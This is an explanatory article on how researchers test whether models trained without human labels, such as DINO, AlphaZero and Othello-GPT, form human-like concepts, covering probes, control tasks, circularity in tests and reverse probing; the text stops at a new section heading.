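# Measuring whether models trained without human labels form human-like concepts

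## Concepts, labels and where human categories enter a test

For most of the 2010s, image-recognition systems learned from photographs that people had labelled by hand with categories such as "tabby cat" and "tiger cat". Researchers have since built vision models that learn from photographs alone, and game-playing programs that learn only by playing against themselves. These systems become very good at telling things apart, although nobody gave them the categories. Machine learning researchers, cognitive scientists and philosophers are still asking whether the groupings these systems form are the concepts people use. The question is awkward to test because nearly every test starts from categories that people already have.

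A vision model trained on millions of unlabelled photographs can separate dogs from cats without having the concept "dog". Given a thousand new pictures, it might place the dogs in one region of its internal space and the cats in another. But if the dogs are mostly outdoors and the cats mostly on furniture, a model that grouped pictures by grass and sofas would produce much the same split. So would one that grouped them by some statistical property of fur that people can't see. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires pictures that the models would group differently, such as a dog asleep on a sofa, a cat in a meadow or a pencil drawing of a poodle.

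### How a model learns without labels

A neural network turns an input into a *representation*, a long list of numbers that are the activations of its internal units. This list is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so the representations of two photographs can be close together or far apart. Training adjusts the network's weights, which moves the points. Supervised training uses human labels as targets, while *self-supervised learning* takes its targets from the data itself. For example, in the masked auto-encoder described in Quanta Magazine's *Self-Taught AI Shows Similarities to How the Brain Works*, the algorithm hides almost three-quarters of each image, and the network fills in the gap and learns from its error against the real image.

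DINO, the ancestor of several current vision models, works by matching instead of filling in. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, cut each training photograph into two large crops and several small ones, and also jittered the colours and blurred the result. Two networks with the same architecture, a "student" and a "teacher", process the crops. The student gets all of them, the teacher only the large ones. Each network outputs a probability distribution over a fixed number of slots, and nobody gives the slots a meaning. Training then changes the student's weights so that its distribution for one crop, $P_s(x')$, comes closer to the teacher's distribution for a different crop of the same photograph, $P_t(x)$. The quantity it minimises is the cross-entropy

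$$H(P_t(x), P_s(x')) = -\sum_k P_t(x)^{(k)} \log P_s(x')^{(k)}.$$

The teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's, with no training signal of their own. Both networks could meet the training objective by giving the same output for every picture. To prevent this, the method subtracts a running mean from the teacher's output, which stops one slot from dominating, and sharpens the output, which stops it from becoming uniform.

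If the network has to match a crop of a dog's ear with a crop of the whole animal, it helps to represent something the two crops have in common. That could be "dog", even though the procedure includes no label for dogs, but it could also be "brown", "on a lawn" or "this particular dog".

Some of what comes out does look like the way people divide up a scene. The network's attention maps, which show the parts of an image that weigh most in its output, tend to follow the outlines of objects. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports an overlap of 45.9 with the reference outlines for DINO, against 27.3 for a network of the same type that learned from labels. (The measure is shared area divided by combined area, as a percentage.)

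Game players use *self-play*. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, starts from random weights and the rules of the game. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate of the final result, $v$. A search procedure uses both to play out possible continuations and returns an improved set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. When the game ends, the rules give a score $z$ of −1, 0 or +1, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

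$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Training therefore moves $v$ towards the actual result and $\mathbf{p}$ towards the moves that the search favoured, while the last term keeps the weights small. The network then plays the next games with the new weights. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading conventional program of the time, after four hours of training. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, had started from databases of recorded games (*Learning to Play*, 2026), which AlphaZero did not have.

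### Grades of "without human labels"

"Without human labels" can mean several things, and the meaning affects what a result can show. The weakest requirement is that nobody attached categories to the training data. A stricter one also rules out human-written text. CLIP, which learns by matching images to text, meets only the weaker requirement, yet *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) counts it among unsupervised models, as is common. Text introduces human concepts, so *label-free* here means that a model learned with neither category labels nor text.

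The strictest requirement is that people didn't choose the data either, and none of the DINO models meets it. The 2021 model learned from ImageNet without the labels, but people had assembled ImageNet category by category. DINOv2's developers wanted a much larger set. According to *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026), they took seed images from curated collections such as ImageNet-22k and Google Landmarks, then retrieved similar-looking pictures from a pool of 1.2 billion web images, which gave 142 million. DINOv3's training set came from about 17 billion public Instagram images, according to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025). Nobody labelled those images, but people still chose what to photograph, how to frame it and what to post. Measuring how far such choices shape what a model learns would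 take controlled training experiments, though *DINOv3* (2025) does compare raw images with sets filtered by clustering or retrieval.

AlphaZero comes closest to the strict requirement, since every position it learned from arose in its own games and its board encoding uses only the rules. People invented chess, but this seems a smaller problem than it sounds, because the interesting question is whether two learners under the same rules form the same ideas. That is why AlphaZero's chess concepts get so much attention from people who probe networks.

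None of the three requirements covers one human contribution. The designers of a self-supervised method decide what counts as "the same thing" when they choose which distortions the network must learn to tolerate. For example, if two crops of one photograph differ in colour and the network must match them anyway, training pushes it to treat colour as less important.

### What it would take to have a concept

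Philosophers don't agree on what concepts are. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) avoids this dispute by looking at what concepts do. Most researchers who design tests in this field take the same approach, usually without saying so. Four working definitions cover nearly all of the tests.

On the simplest view, a concept is a set of instances. "Metro" applies to the systems in Munich and London but not to a bus, and a learner has the concept if it can sort cases this way. Our vision model therefore has the concept "dog" if it groups dogs together and leaves everything else out.

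A second definition, popular with people who study the insides of networks, treats a concept as a direction in activation space. The "dog" direction, for example, is the average representation of many dog photographs minus the average for photographs without dogs. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that networks encode concepts as such directions. A direction computed from one set of pictures could be an accident of that set, so it matters whether the "dog" direction stays the same indoors and outdoors, in daylight and at night. Neuroscientists call a representation "abstract" when the direction stays the same across contexts. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) notes that this alignment can rise and fall during training and is seldom perfect in realistic settings.

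A concept may also be a position in a structure of similarities. People judge a zebra to be more like a horse than a giraffe. Someone who judged it to be more like a giraffe would have an unusual concept of zebras, even if they always labelled them correctly.

The remaining definition treats a concept as a rule that guides behaviour. The survey *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026) describes infants who form a hypothesis from a few noisy examples and apply it to new things. Freiesleben's example is a child who can add numbers she has never added before. He turns this idea into a demanding standard for networks. Part of a network represents a concept if it becomes active for instances of the concept and if removing or altering that part also removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions.

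A model can pass by one definition and fail by another, and Kauffmann and colleagues found a real case. They took SimCLR and BarlowTwins, two self-supervised vision models that also learn from crops, and fitted a simple classifier on their representations to sort photographs into ImageNet's 16 classes of fish. The classifiers reached a decent accuracy of 82.2% and 83.1%. The team then traced the similarity between pairs of representations to the image regions responsible for it, and found that pictures of fish came out as similar because there were people in them. Anglers presumably pose with some species and not with others. When the team kept only images that contained humans and rebalanced the classes, accuracy dropped to 78.6% and 75.6%.

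These drops are not huge, and a classifier that still gets three-quarters of 16 classes right must be using a good deal of information about fish. The models therefore do reasonably well by the set-of-instances definition, but badly by the similarity definition, because the similarity between two fish pictures depends mostly on things other than the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this to the training method. A person in the centre of the frame is enough to match two crops, so the network can learn to match them largely without using the fish.

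Behaviour on odd new cases can also separate the definitions. Josh McDermott's laboratory at MIT synthesises images and sounds that are meaningless noise to a person but that a network can't distinguish from real signals. Quanta Magazine reported in 2022 that both supervised and self-supervised networks made this error. A model's "dog" category may therefore match ours on every photograph ever taken and still include images that people see as noise.

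In *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts*, Shani (2026) took words that people had sorted into categories and sorted them again using nine mathematical accounts of a category. The representations came from a language model, so the results don't bear directly on label-free vision, but they show how much a score can change when only the account of "category" and its supporting data change. The table gives two scores. Matched accuracy is the share of words placed correctly when the method's groups are paired with the human categories in the most favourable way. The adjusted Rand index measures how well two groupings agree about which pairs of words belong together, with 0 for chance and 1 for identical groupings.

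| What makes a category | Fitted on human labels? | Matched accuracy | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever a trained classifier assigns (optimization) | Yes | 0.833 | 0.717 |
| The most probable of several fitted distributions (probability) | Yes | 0.801 | 0.672 |
| A cluster in space (geometry) | No | 0.607 | 0.400 |
| Short paths in a network of word relations (graph) | No | 0.552 | 0.369 |
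| A compression that keeps relevant information (information) | No | 0.538 | 0.363 |
| Closeness across training checkpoints (dynamical) | No | 0.541 | 0.355 |
| Necessary and sufficient features (logic) | Yes | 0.560 | 0.335 |
| Shared sets of features (algebra) | No | 0.394 | 0.193 |
| The same pattern of relations (category theory) | No | 0.249 | 0.062 |

Shani rightly warns against reading this as a ranking. Three of the methods used the human labels, and the methods don't all cover the same words. Those that use only the language model's representations cover 952 words, while the algebraic one covers 569. A better comparison is between the first and third rows, which use the same representations of the same words. The model scores 0.833 if having a category means that a classifier can find it with the help of labels, but 0.607 if it means that the category forms a cluster without them.

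Shani's most instructive example is "crowbar", which people classify as a carpenter's tool. All four accounts that draw only on the language model's representations group it with birds, because the model processes words in fragments and "crowbar" begins with "crow". Nine of its ten nearest neighbours are birds. The four methods agree because they share one flawed input, and several tests on the same network can agree for the same reason.

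All of this still assumes that we are looking for concepts people already have. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it effectively, so the boundary changes over time. For example, "smartphone" wasn't a human concept a hundred years ago. A *human-like* concept is a grouping that both people and the model already use and extend to new cases in the same way. A *human-learnable* concept is a model's grouping that people can learn from examples, whether or not they had it before. Suppose our vision model groups together all animals photographed from below at close range. There's no word for that grouping, but most people could learn it from a dozen pictures. A grouping by texture too fine for the eye to resolve would be neither human-like nor human-learnable. Freiesleben thinks networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts,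 though the evidence comes mostly from networks trained with labels.

### Four places where human categories get in

A test is *circular* to the degree that the human categories put into it, rather than the model, determine its result. Human categories can enter at four points, and it helps to check each point separately.

- **The items shown.** Whoever picks the pictures decides which distinctions can turn up at all. A thousand photographs at eye level can't reveal a grouping by camera angle.
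- **The hypotheses searched.** A search for "dog" can find "dog" or fail to find it. It can't find something else.
- **The names or scores given.** Someone has to look at a cluster and call it "dogs", or grade how dog-like it is. That someone may be a language model, which learned from human text.
- **The standard of comparison.** The final number usually measures agreement with human labels or human judgments.

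In the headline result for DINO, human categories came in at all four points of the check. Caron and colleagues froze the network, stored its representations of ImageNet's labelled training images, and classified each new image by a vote among the labels of its nearest stored neighbours. With a small DINO model, this method got 78.3% right. ImageNet supplied the items, its categories were the only hypotheses, and its labels supplied both the names and the standard for a correct answer.

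The number is still informative because the model could have failed. With a thousand categories, blind guessing would be right about once in a thousand tries. But the human input fixed the range of possible answers. The result is therefore good evidence that one can recover human categories from the representations, but almost no evidence about which groupings the model would show if people hadn't supplied any.

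AlphaZero's openings are a milder case. Silver and colleagues listed the 12 opening sequences that people play most often and found that AlphaZero had discovered each one during training and played it frequently. The overlap is striking because AlphaZero was trained without human games. But the test started from a list of human openings, so it doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's own repertoire is familiar. Measuring that would require starting with the openings AlphaZero plays most often and counting how many of them people play.

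Human input can also enter a test through settings that look technical. In Shani's comparison, whenever a method required a preset number of groups, she used the number of human categories. This is sensible for comparing methods fairly, but it means those methods can't reveal whether a representation falls naturally into a different number of groups, such as three or three hundred.

A score may also reflect no learning at all, a problem these four points don't catch. A network with random weights already gives similar outputs for similar images because of how it is built. If the black dogs in a test set are mostly darker than the cats, an untrained network can separate a fair number of them. Researchers can account for this with an *untrained baseline*, which applies the same measurement to the same architecture with random weights. They then credit training only with the difference between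 the two scores. Both scores use the same items and labels, so subtracting one from the other doesn't remove the circularity.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The boldest claim these measurements could test is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. It holds that the physical world can mostly be summarised. For example, temperature, pressure and volume are enough to predict how a gas affects things some distance away, and the paths of the individual molecules hardly matter. A wide variety of learners should therefore converge on the same summaries, which should be the concepts people use every day. If this is right, a model trained without human labels should form the concept "dog" for much the same reason that people do.

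*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) makes the idea precise. Two agents can make identical predictions with entirely different internal variables, so Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the other's. They split the observations into two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and assume that each agent's variable accounts for everything the parts have in common, so that the parts are independent given its value. They prove that the first agent's variable is then guaranteed to be a function of the second's exactly when it can also be worked out from either part alone. For two separate portions of a gas in equilibrium, temperature meets both conditions, because it can be worked out from either portion and the molecules in one portion are independent of those in the other once it is known. The result still holds approximately when the conditions are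 only approximately met, but it requires the agents to agree on their predictions and on how to split the observations, and in many situations no variable meets both conditions.

"Dog" probably doesn't qualify for two crops of one photograph, because the crops also share a coat colour, the light and a lawn. But a weaker theorem in the same paper still applies. Under that theorem, anything that can be determined from either part alone must be a function of any variable that accounts for everything the parts share. So if each crop is enough to tell that there's a dog, the internal state of a model that captured everything common to the crops would have to contain that information. DINO isn't the kind of probabilistic model the theorem covers, so this is suggestive at best, but it gives a reason to expect that human categories will often be recoverable from a good model, perhaps by a very complicated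 function, even if the model never uses them as units.

The hypothesis has a stronger and a weaker version. The stronger, *unique* version is that there is one natural set of abstractions, on which people and machines both converge. The weaker, *useful* version is that a limited number of abstractions are good for prediction, that people use some of them, and that a capable learner will probably have ours among its own. Differences between human cultures count against the unique version, since cultures have categorised colours and conceived of navigation at sea in quite different ways. Finding the concept "dog" in a model trained without labels supports the useful version. The unique version also requires that the model not have many equally good groupings that people lack, and a test that searches only for human concepts can't find those.

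## Supervised probes for human concepts

The most direct way to test whether a label-free model has the concept "dog" is to try to predict the label "dog" from its representations. Researchers do this with a *probe*, a small classifier or regression that they train on the model's representations of pictures people have labelled, without changing the model. If the probe then labels new pictures correctly, the representations must contain information that correlates with the label. The best-known evidence that a label-free model has human concepts, a study of AlphaZero, comes from probes. However, probes can detect concepts that a model doesn't use and miss ones that it does.

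### How a linear probe works

Take a vision model that represents each photograph as a list $\mathbf{z}$ of 768 numbers, which is a common size. We run the frozen model on several thousand photographs that people have marked "dog" or "not dog", and store the lists. A linear probe multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant $b$ (the bias term), and squashes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

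$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

The output estimates the probability that the photograph shows a dog. Training adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ until the estimates match the labels as well as possible. Geometrically, this puts a flat boundary through the space with the dogs on one side, and $\mathbf{w}$ is perpendicular to the boundary. For a graded property, such as how much of the picture the dog fills, the probe leaves out $\sigma$ and becomes a linear regression. The probe's *held-out accuracy* is the share of photographs outside its training set that it classifies correctly.

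Held-out accuracy measures how much information about a concept a very simple probe can extract from a representation. It doesn't measure whether the information is present, because a photograph of a dog already contains everything the model could know about that dog. Later processing can't add to this information, but it changes how hard it is to extract. Held-out accuracy is therefore most useful for comparing layers, or a trained network with an untrained one. The probe has to be simple because a large enough network could learn to recognise dogs from the raw pixels alone, and its success then wouldn't be evidence about the model.

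### Why a perfect fit means little

Even a linear probe can fit a great deal. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted the ways in which a flat boundary can split $N$ points in $d$ dimensions into two groups. If the points are in general position (in 768 dimensions, this means that no 769 of them lie on one flat surface), the count is

$$C(N, d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{N-1}{k}.$$

There are $2^N$ possible labellings of $N$ points. With $d = 768$ and $N = 769$, a probe with a bias term can fit all of them, including one made by tossing a coin for each photograph. With 1,538 photographs, the sum includes exactly half of the binomial terms, so the probe can fit exactly half of all labellings. With 2,000 photographs, the chance that it can fit a coin-toss labelling is far below one in a billion billion.

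A held-out test reveals this error because no probe can predict new coin tosses, so the probe's accuracy on new pictures falls to 50%. The test doesn't reveal a shortcut that works on both the training and test pictures. If most of the dogs are outdoors in both sets, a probe that detects grass instead of dogs will score well on both.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

Most early reports of human concepts inside neural networks studied networks trained on human photographs, text or categories, so the concepts may have come from the training data. AlphaZero avoids this problem because it learned chess only from its own games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) chose it for that reason in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. They argue that if human concepts appear even there, we should expect them in other capable systems too.

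In this study, a concept is a function that takes a chess position and returns a number. "Has both bishops" returns 1 or 0, while "mobility" returns a score for how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. A program can compute these values, so nobody had to label positions by hand. The team took 93 functions from the evaluation code of Stockfish 8, which encodes its programmers' knowledge of things like material, king safety and threats. These 93 are variants of 13 basic concepts, split by side and by phase of the game. The team wrote another 116 functions for more specific patterns, such as forks, pins and passed pawns.

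The positions came from 100,000 games in ChessBase, an archive of human play. Each of the 20 layers in AlphaZero's network has 16,384 activations, and the team fitted a separate probe for every concept, at every layer, at many points during a million steps of training. Each fit minimises, apart from a small penalty on the bias,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\bigl(g(\mathbf{z}_n) - c_n\bigr)^2 + \lambda \lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1,$$

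where $c_n$ is the true value of the concept in position $n$. The term with $\lambda$ pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe can draw on only a small part of the layer. The training sets had between 50,363 and 100,000 positions. By Cover's formula, a probe on 16,384 activations has at best an even chance of fitting random yes-or-no labels for 32,770 positions, so the training sets were comfortably past the point where fitting is free.

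The score for a graded concept is the share of its variation that the probe accounts for on 30,000 held-out positions,

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - g_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2},$$

which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts, the team rescaled accuracy so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1. Each concept then has a grid of scores, with layers along one axis and training steps along the other. They call the picture of this grid a what-when-where plot.

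In the journal version of the study, McGrath and colleagues (2022) point out that the grid contains two baselines: layer zero is the raw board, and step zero is the network with random weights. If a concept scores well at either edge, training doesn't explain the score. For example, a probe can read the plain count of one side's material from the raw board at any training step. But many other concepts score low at both edges and high inside the grid. The score for Stockfish's total evaluation of a position starts to rise substantially only after 16,000 steps, reaches an $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten layers at 64,000 steps, and levels off at 128,000. Scores for many of the other concepts begin to climb at around 32,000 steps. A second training run produced much the same plots.

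One of the more surprising successes was "the opponent threatens mate in one". The probe's accuracy on it rose from layer to layer, so the network seems to compute something about the opponent's next move before any search. But the number of a player's own pawns on the same colour of square as their bishop scored low even at its best, and a few concepts stayed near zero throughout. Scores for threats and for piece imbalance peaked in an early layer and then dropped sharply, possibly because later layers discard the information or encode it in a way a linear probe can't detect.

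The 0.75 for Stockfish's total score doesn't show that AlphaZero represents Stockfish's concept specifically. Both programs estimate who is winning, so their estimates would correlate even if AlphaZero computed its own differently. The probe's largest errors suggest that it picked up AlphaZero's own estimate, at least in part. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe's estimate was better for White than Stockfish's score, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's search continues until an exchange of pieces is over, so its evaluation function can ignore a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through the exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account.

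Other evidence gives the probe results some support. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and co-author of the study, compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before seeing the numerical results. He thought the version at 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of material, and that the main advance between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. This fits a separate analysis in which the team predicted AlphaZero's own evaluation from six of Stockfish's broad concepts. Material mattered early, while the weights on king safety, threats and mobility grew substantially only from 32,000 steps. Kramnik and Stockfish's programmers share a vocabulary, so their agreement can't rule out that AlphaZero also has concepts outside it, but it makes it unlikely that the probe results are a statistical accident.

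AlphaZero also took a different path to these concepts than humans did. Its preferences for the first move narrowed during training, from 4.32 bits of entropy (all 20 moves equally likely) to an average of 2.86. Recorded human play became more varied, rising from 0.33 bits before 1800 to 1.87 at the end of the twentieth century. Preferences also differed between training runs. In one main line of the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four runs strongly preferred a knight move for Black and the other two a pawn move. Many players now consider the two moves equally good. The team made concept plots for two runs, and these were consistent, so similar concepts can apparently go with quite different play.

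### What controls can repair

McGrath and colleagues also fitted probes to random targets, drawing a number independently for each position. The score was zero everywhere, as it had to be, because nothing about a held-out position can predict a number unrelated to it. This control can reveal a leak between the training and test data, but not how much of a high score comes from memorising.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a control for memorisation by probes. The probes predict a word's part of speech, from 45 options, using the representations of ELMo, a language model. The control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn this task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Memorising also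 improves accuracy on held-out data, because the same words recur in the test sentences. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones. The difference, 26.0 points, is the probe's selectivity. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random one. Its selectivity was only 4.5, so its high accuracy is very weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's second layer was less accurate than the first (96.6% versus 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 versus 26.0).

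The same problem can arise with pictures. If photographs of the same dog appear in both the training and test sets, a probe could pass by memorising individual dogs. To check for this, we would give each dog a random label and see how well a probe learns those labels. The equivalent in chess would be a random label for each game, since two positions from one game often share a pawn structure. Memorising games probably makes little difference to McGrath and colleagues' results, because they drew only about 160,000 positions in total from 100,000 games.

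Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they are a poor stand-in for anything in natural language because the best solution to a control task is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests the assumption that control-task accuracy depends only on the probe, by running the same probes on a model with random weights. Control accuracy dropped substantially, so it also depends on the representation. Selectivity is therefore more a comparison of how easily the probe can read part of speech and word identity than a correction for the probe's capacity.

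Researchers still use the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the insides of networks, presents selectivity as the check on a high probe score, and in recent studies researchers design the control around the shortcut they most suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes separate successful from failed internal states of language models. Success rates vary with a state's position, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The equivalent for our dog probe would be to shuffle the labels "dog" and "cat" among pictures with the same background.

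Two other studies vary the design. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs. On a task with a baseline of 0.5, the control probes averaged between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real probes reached at least 0.9997. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares its results with those from random directions as well as random labels, and judges each result against the spread of the control scores. These studies deal with language models or networks that process symbol sequences, but the controls are not specific to text.

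### Decodable, but not used

Controls of this kind don't show that the model uses the information a probe detects. McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation. If AlphaZero represented something that nearly always accompanies a human concept, the probe would detect that instead, and testing on held-out positions from the same archive wouldn't reveal the difference.

A probe can also read a property that the model doesn't represent as a single unit. If one linear probe can read mobility from a layer and another can read the number of pawns, then a third can read 0.3 times the mobility plus 0.7 times the number of pawns, which nobody would call a concept. Stockfish's total score combines its other scores, so a probe might compute it from those scores even if AlphaZero doesn't represent the total itself.

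The usual remedy is to change the representation and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. This is awkward in chess because the concepts are entangled. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that can't move without putting its own king in check. Taking that queen out of danger would also change something else about the position. Researchers can edit the activations directly, but this may put the network into a state that never occurs in play, where its output may be meaningless.

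### Othello-GPT and the wrong question

Probes can also miss information that a network does represent. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, of the kind used in language models, to predict legal moves from the list of moves so far. The network, Othello-GPT, was never given a picture of the board. Its input represented each square as one of 60 symbols and did not indicate which squares are neighbours. One version learned from about 140,000 human championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. The version trained on random games predicted an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

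Li and colleagues then probed for whether each square was empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" is wrong about 47% of the time. The table gives each kind of probe's lowest error rate across the eight layers.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| With one hidden layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

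*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that the network represents the Othello board in a linear form, whereas earlier work had concluded that the representation was not a simple linear one. Its probes predict whether a disc is "mine" or "yours" for the player whose turn it is, and they reach high accuracy by the fourth layer on 1,000 held-out games. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) gives an error rate below 10% for these improved probes.

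The wording matters because a linear probe can't multiply two features. Let $m$ be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let $p$ be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A disc is black if it's mine on Black's turn or yours on White's, so its colour is the product $m \times p$. No weighted sum of $m$ and $p$ equals their product, so a linear probe for colour fails even if the network encodes both perfectly. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product. The linear probe can still separate empty squares from occupied ones, and random guesses about the colour of the occupied 47% would give an error rate of about 23.5% across all squares. The linear probes on the trained networks had error rates close to that, between 20.4% and 24.3%.

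Black and white were the natural concepts to test in Othello because people watching a game see black and white discs. "Mine" and "yours" are also ordinary human concepts, but researchers had to think of testing them. The AlphaZero study didn't face this problem because the network's input always shows the board from the side of the player to move, and the team defined its concepts in the same terms.

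Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses its representation of the board. They picked a square, such as one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations step by step until their hidden-layer probe classified the disc as black. They then let the network finish its computation and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They report that they could control the network's predictions this way, which is much stronger evidence that the network uses the representation than the probe's low error rate is.

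This episode is also a fairly good argument for probes. Li and colleagues made a claim precise enough for others to check and correct within a year. In a probing study, researchers state the hypothesis before they see the result, so it can fail, as the concept about pawns and bishops did in AlphaZero. A clear negative would be much harder to get from someone who looks through a model's clusters and tries to name them.

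However, such a negative result applies only to the wording of the concept and the type of probe tested. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a sparse probe for "the queen is under attack". If the network represents the attack at whichever square the queen occupies, the penalty on the weights may make the probe use only the squares where the queen most often stands. The score would then be below 1 even though the network contains all of the information.

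### What the list of concepts leaves out

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method risks "overlooking anything we have not included in our concept set". Their plots suggest that they did overlook something, since most scores stop rising after about ten of the 20 layers. The later layers are either selecting moves or computing things outside the 209 concepts. The positions also come from recorded human games, so they can't show what AlphaZero represents in positions that people never reach. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, a later study in which grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's own concepts, describes looking at the machine through human knowledge as a bias that limits discovery.

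As a first attempt to get around the list, McGrath and colleagues used *non-negative matrix factorisation*. At each layer, every square of the board has 256 activations, none of them negative. The method approximates them as a sum of a few fixed patterns,

$$\hat{\mathbf{Z}} \approx \boldsymbol{\Omega}\mathbf{F}, \qquad \boldsymbol{\Omega}, \mathbf{F} \ge 0,$$

where $\mathbf{F}$ holds the patterns (the factors) and $\boldsymbol{\Omega}$ records how strongly each factor is present on each square. No human concept enters the calculation, although the team did choose the number of factors, 36 per layer, which makes 720 in total. They then displayed the factors on boards and looked for a meaning.

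One factor followed the diagonal moves available to a player, and in the first layer it covered only moves of up to three squares. A factor in the third layer seemed to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. But most of the factors in the later layers remain unexplained. They may be concepts that people lack, the number of factors may have been wrong, or the method may not suit those layers. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a much larger dictionary of features, are a more recent approach to the same problem.

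It's also possible to keep the human concepts and measure how much they fail to explain. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, turn the probe around, so that it predicts the model's groupings from human concepts. They first sort a model's representations of ImageNet photographs into 1,000 clusters by distance. They then describe each photograph with a long list of yes-or-no labels for objects, scenes, materials, textures and so on, most of which come from other networks that learned from human labels. Finally, they train a linear classifier to predict a photograph's cluster from its list of labels. The score is the mutual information between the cluster $f_K$ and the labels $y$,

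$$I(f_K; y) = H(f_K) - H(f_K \mid y),$$

which is the uncertainty about the cluster minus the uncertainty that remains once we know the labels. They rescale it so that 100 is the maximum.

This approach works on combinations of concepts where an ordinary probe fails. In their illustration, a model puts red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles into four tight clusters at the corners of a square, with the two red clusters diagonally opposite. A linear probe for "red" then does no better than chance, for the same reason that the probe for black discs failed in Othello-GPT. But "red" and "square" together identify the cluster exactly, so the reverse probe gets a perfect score.

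Ordinary and reverse probing can rank models differently. Among networks of one older type, a version of DINO scored higher than MoCo-v3 on ordinary probe accuracy (75.3% to 74.6%) but lower on the reverse measure (68.7 to 71.5). Reverse probing can also expose what a cluster depends on. MoCo-v2 had two clusters that both looked like "French horn", and they could be distinguished by their labels only after Laina and colleagues added "person" to the list. SimCLR and BarlowTwins similarly grouped fish by the anglers holding them. An ordinary probe for "French horn" could have scored well without revealing that people affected the clustering.

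For the strongest models, the ImageNet labels accounted for most of the score. MoCo-v3 scored 67.7 with those labels alone, and no other group of concepts added more than 1.5 points. MoCo-v3 was trained without the labels, but people had assembled its training images category by category, so the data may have supplied much of the structure.

A probe's weights also depend on which properties occur together in its training pictures. A "dog" probe trained on holiday photographs and another trained on indoor pictures may point in different directions in the same frozen model. When Laina and colleagues moved their comparison from ImageNet to Places-365, a collection of scenes, the ranking of models mostly held. But SwAV, which had trailed SeLa-v2 by about a point on ImageNet, led it by 58.0 to 56.7 on Places-365, and both scores were more than ten points lower than on ImageNet. The choice of pictures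 could therefore change which of two similar models appears closer to human concepts.

For a newer and larger version of DINO, a classifier using the human labels predicted the right cluster out of 1,000 for 73% of the held-out photographs, compared with 92% for a similar network trained on labels. The remaining 27% probably overstates what human concepts leave unexplained, because the automatic labels contain mistakes, the classifier is only linear, and two nearly identical photographs can fall on opposite sides of a cluster boundary. Some of the 27% may still reflect groupings that people don't have, but the score doesn't distinguish those from the errors.

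## Unsupervised discovery of features

To find groupings that no one has listed in advance, researchers first look for patterns in a model's representations and then interpret them. This requires no labels, but it does require an assumption about how a network represents concepts. The results depend heavily on that assumption, and two reasonable assumptions can yield different concepts from the same model.

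### From clusters to dictionaries

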